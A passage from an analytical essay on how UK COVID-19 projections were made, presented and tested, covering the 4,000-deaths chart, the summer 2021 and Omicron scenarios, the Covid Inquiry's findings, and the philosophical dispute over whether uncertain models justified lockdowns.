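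The comparison between strategies still holds, because faster growth makes mitigation look worse and a twofold or threefold error in projected bed demand would not close an eightfold gap.

### When a projection changes the outcome

Suppose that 1,000 people in a large country are infected and infections are growing at a rate of 0.20 a day. A careful modeller projects 403,000 infected in thirty days if the government does nothing. A careless one estimates the rate at 0.30 and projects 8.1 million. The government believes one of them and imposes a lockdown, and thirty days later 550 people are infected. This outcome contradicts neither projection, because both assumed that the government would do nothing.

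Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths should therefore not be scored against the actual toll. But the same argument also protects careless modellers from criticism. It protects the most alarming projections most, because a government is more likely to act on them, and projections that assumed no action can then no longer be tested. Northcott's complaint that an untestable model gets no feedback applies most strongly to these projections.

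Some projections can be tested even when governments change policy in response to them. People who die of COVID-19 usually caught it about three weeks earlier, so a lockdown can hardly change the deaths of the next two or three weeks and can't explain a projection's errors over that period. Modellers can also rerun a frozen model with the policy that the government actually adopted and compare the results with what happened. An evaluation of the US Scenario Modeling Hub did something close to this by scoring only the weeks when a scenario's assumptions had roughly held. An alarming projection can also be tested when a government sees it but does not act on it.

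Each of these is incomplete, mainly because people change their behaviour without being told to. When a wave is smaller than projected, a modeller can always attribute the difference to voluntary caution, and will sometimes be right. That explanation can be checked if someone measured people's contacts over the same weeks.

### 4,000 deaths a day

At a press conference on 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a four-week lockdown for England from 5 November, and his scientific advisers showed a chart of winter scenarios from several modelling groups. The highest curve, from a model run by Public Health England and Cambridge University, passed 4,000 deaths a day in December, and newspapers led with that figure. Most of the other curves peaked at around 2,000.

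The curve was about three weeks old, and the modellers had already produced lower figures. It could also be checked on the day, since it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual average was between 250 and 300. There had been no lockdown, and local restrictions were too recent to have affected deaths much. The curve quadrupled from there to its December level, and the same growth from the actual average would have given a little over 1,000 deaths a day.

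On 5 November, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, criticised the presentation. It said the government had not consistently published the data and assumptions behind its figures in time, which could confuse the public and damage confidence in official numbers. Officials also corrected a second chart from the same press conference, lowering the upper end of a six-week projection from about 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000.

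After the lockdown began, average daily deaths levelled off below 500, then rose again as the Alpha variant spread, reaching about 1,250 in January during another lockdown. The curve that projected 4,000 deaths a day had already proved wrong before the first of these lockdowns started. Critics' comparison of 4,000 with 1,250 is therefore irrelevant, as is defenders' reply that two lockdowns came in between.

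The lockdown may still have been necessary despite the projection's failure. Hospital admissions were rising quickly, and shorter-range projections suggested the NHS would run out of beds. Ministers could have made the case for lockdown without the most dramatic curve, and showing it gave their opponents something easy to criticise.

### The summer of 2021

England planned to lift its remaining legal restrictions on 21 June 2021. When the Delta variant spread, Johnson postponed the date to 19 July, partly because models suggested that four more weeks of vaccination would lower the coming peak.

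In early July the modelling groups advising the government expected a peak of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day and 100 to 200 deaths. Sajid Javid, the health secretary, said that reported cases could reach 100,000 a day. Ferguson called that figure almost inevitable on 18 July. The government reopened anyway, judging that vaccines had weakened the link between infection and death.

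Average daily reported cases peaked at about 47,000 almost exactly when Ferguson was speaking, then fell by nearly half in two weeks. Admissions in England stayed below 1,000 a day until Omicron arrived, and deaths stayed at around 100 a day. The hospital projections were a little high, and the expectation for cases was badly wrong.

This time the government had not tightened its rules in response, so the modellers could not say that their warning had prevented the outcome. The poorly identified coefficient was the speed at which people would return to normal, which nobody could fit in advance. Contact surveys found little increase in contacts after 19 July. Schools had also closed for the summer, a football tournament that had brought people together in pubs and homes was over, and hundreds of thousands of people a week were getting notifications to isolate from the NHS app. When R is close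 to 1, small changes like these determine whether a wave grows or shrinks, as in Spain's first lockdown.

### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, Omicron infections were doubling every two to three days. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine projected between about 25,000 and 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April 2022, depending on how well the variant escaped immunity and how well boosters worked. On 18 December, SPI-M-O, the UK government's modelling group, projected that without further measures daily hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 to 10,000 and daily deaths at 600 to 6,000.

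These scenarios assumed that Omicron was about as severe as Delta, which could not be checked against the growth of cases. Future admissions are the number of infections multiplied by the share of infected people who need a hospital. In mid-December, Britain had good evidence on infections but almost none on that share, apart from encouraging reports from South Africa. Within a week, British studies of early patients found that Omicron cases were much less likely than Delta cases to end in hospital. The UK Health Security Agency put the reduction at 50 to 70 percent.

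England had already brought in face coverings and advice to work from home, and the government was speeding up boosters. The cabinet met on 20 December and added no restrictions in England before Christmas. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland imposed further limits.

Admissions in England peaked at a little over 2,000 a day, and deaths across the UK never averaged more than about 300 a day. Both were below the SPI-M-O ranges, even though the policy condition had roughly held. Most of the error came from one assumed coefficient, severity. Cutting it to half for admissions and a third for deaths changes the ranges to 1,500 to 5,000 admissions and 200 to 2,000 deaths a day, and both outcomes then fall inside, near the low end.

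A lower-severity scenario would have shown the cabinet how much the projections depended on that coefficient. When a journalist asked why there wasn't one, Graham Medley, the epidemiologist who chaired SPI-M-O, replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." Officials wanted to see the cases in which they might have to act. Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for planning hospital capacity, but most readers mistook the resulting range for a range of likely outcomes.

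The wave was still large. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a local site's extracts from the official inquiry report, gives figures of 5 million infections at the peak and more than 30,000 deaths in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022. England's share of those deaths would be about 25,000, which is at the very bottom of the London team's projected range even though it covers a longer period.

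### How officials read the projections

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on core decision-making in November 2025. In the statement on its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late". All four UK governments knew early in 2020 that up to 80 percent of people would be infected in the reasonable worst case, with very heavy loss of life, but they did not act urgently in February. Report 9 made the same share famous in March, so the number was not the main thing that changed in the middle of that month.

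A worst-case scenario, like most scenarios, comes without a probability, which makes it easy to set aside. An official told that 80 percent of the population might be infected, and also that the country is well prepared, cannot tell from the scenario whether to expect it. The scenario had started to look like a forecast by mid-March, when British patients were in intensive care and Italian hospitals were close to collapse.

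The Inquiry heard evidence that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, struggled with the material. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary in May 2020 that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting on schools, and he described Johnson's difficulty with graphs and relative risks several other times. Vallance also testified that advisers in other European countries had the same trouble explaining exponential growth to their leaders. The diary is one exasperated adviser's account, but it is consistent with the reception of the 4,000 figure, when people repeated the peak of a curve without the conditions attached to it.

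openDemocracy reports that Medley told the Inquiry the government had not shared its policies with the modellers or told them what outcome it would count as a success. Modellers who don't know which options ministers are considering have to guess which scenarios to run, and they can't tell ministers which of two acceptable policies does less harm. The Inquiry likewise found that the lack of clear objectives held back SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, though it praised the quality and speed of SAGE's advice. According to the extracts in East Devon Watch, SAGE's members came in through existing networks, with no systematic process for getting a sufficient breadth of expertise.

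Hallett thought ministers gave the false impression that scientists alone made the decisions by repeatedly saying they were "following the science". Some of the scientists received threats. Keir Starmer, the prime minister when the report came out, told Parliament that Hallett had also found that the advice lacked proper economic and social modelling (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 20th November 2025*, 2025). Ministers had projections of deaths but no comparable projections of lost schooling or debt.

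The Inquiry rejected the claim that the March 2020 lockdown was a mistake. It concluded that the governments had clear and compelling advice to lock down by then, and that they had no other choice only because they had waited. Locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48 percent.

That figure is also a projection. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, notes that it comes from modelling, and it matches a result that Imperial College researchers published in 2021 from a compartmental model of England's first wave. Imposing the same lockdown a week earlier removes that week's growth, so a 48 percent fall implies that infections roughly doubled between 16 and 23 March. If they had kept doubling every three and a half days, the fall would have been 75 percent. The estimate therefore depends on how much the voluntary measures of 16 March had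 already slowed transmission, and it assumes that people would have obeyed an order just as well before they had seen a week of rising deaths. It is safe to conclude that an earlier lockdown would have led to a fall, but the 48 percent figure is far more precise than the evidence supports, and it can't be tested because the earlier lockdown never happened.

According to the extract in East Devon Watch, the Inquiry recommends planning for many scenarios before the next pandemic and considering the short and long term together. It gives Omicron as a warning example. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that escapes immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but no government had a detailed plan for one.

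### Were weak models enough to justify lockdowns?

Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, argued that governments failed in a duty of competence when they imposed lockdowns. They start from the liberal presumption that freedom is the default, so the more a government restricts it, the better its justification has to be. A court, for example, may not imprison a defendant on thin evidence. Lockdowns confined whole populations, and Brennan and his colleagues judged the data and models behind them too poor to meet any plausible standard.

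The argument does not depend on lockdowns having been the wrong policy. In an extract on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the three philosophers concede that on a simple comparison of costs and benefits, staying open was as hard to justify as closing down. But they think closing down carries a heavier burden of justification.

Van Basshuysen and White answered the factual part of this criticism. The critics had cited the World Health Organization's early death rate of 3.4 percent, which counted deaths among reported cases, while Report 9 assumed 0.9 percent of all infections, close to later estimates. They had also portrayed Ferguson as a habitual exaggerator who had predicted 136,000 cases of the human form of mad cow disease. His group had said that the data were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 cases. By reporting such a wide range, they acknowledged that the data did not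 identify some coefficients, including the incubation period.

The critics also argued that the model must be wrong about places without lockdowns. They relied on a study of Sweden that projected more than 15,000 deaths by the end of April 2020 even under strict measures, several times the real number. Van Basshuysen and White replied that this study used some of Imperial's inputs but a different model. Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2021) responded in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* that their claims had been misconstrued, and added a comparison with Florida. They calculated Florida's 6.7 percent share of the 2.2 million projected American deaths as about 147,000, far more than Florida had.

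Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers*, objected that the projection of 2.2 million US deaths assumed no spontaneous change in anyone's behaviour. Ferguson himself has said that this was never really going to happen. The objection is correct, but they do not acknowledge that if no country would ever meet the condition, no country's experience could show the figure to be wrong. Only its inputs, such as the fatality rate, can be tested, and those happened to hold up. The first-wave death totals projected for the suppression scenarios would have been a better target for criticism, because they were too low.

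White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021), in *When is Lockdown Justified?*, defend only the initial decision to lock down, and only in rich countries that could cushion the effects. They accept the presumption of liberty in ordinary times but argue that two features of March 2020 weakened it. People going about their normal business were putting others at serious risk, which is a standard liberal ground for restriction. The danger was also imminent, so waiting for better evidence would itself have settled the matter. They compare the first lockdown to holding a suspect for 24 hours before charging him, which the police may do on less evidence than a conviction needs.

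They grant that many of the models' coefficients were poorly constrained and that precise death counts would have claimed too much. But they argue that officials could still use the results to estimate orders of magnitude and to draw qualitative conclusions, such as that only suppression would keep hospitals within capacity. They cite an analysis of CovidSim which found that the model's results depended mainly on three coefficients, and that varying these would probably leave the projections within the same order of magnitude.

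That defence works for Report 9 because the gap between the strategies was so wide, but it covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. Two of the three sensitive coefficients, the delay before cases isolate and the effect of distancing, describe the measures themselves, and a government needs them to choose between a moderate restriction and a strict one. An order-of-magnitude estimate would not show a government whether it faced epidemic A or epidemic B. Van Basshuysen and White accept that the critics might have had a case if only models like IHME's had been available.

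Urgency might justify a lower standard of evidence for a few weeks in March 2020, but not the use of a three-week-old curve in October, when checking it against the latest deaths would have taken an afternoon. By that autumn Britain had mass testing, regular infection surveys and months of data, and the Inquiry calls the repetition of the spring's failures inexcusable.
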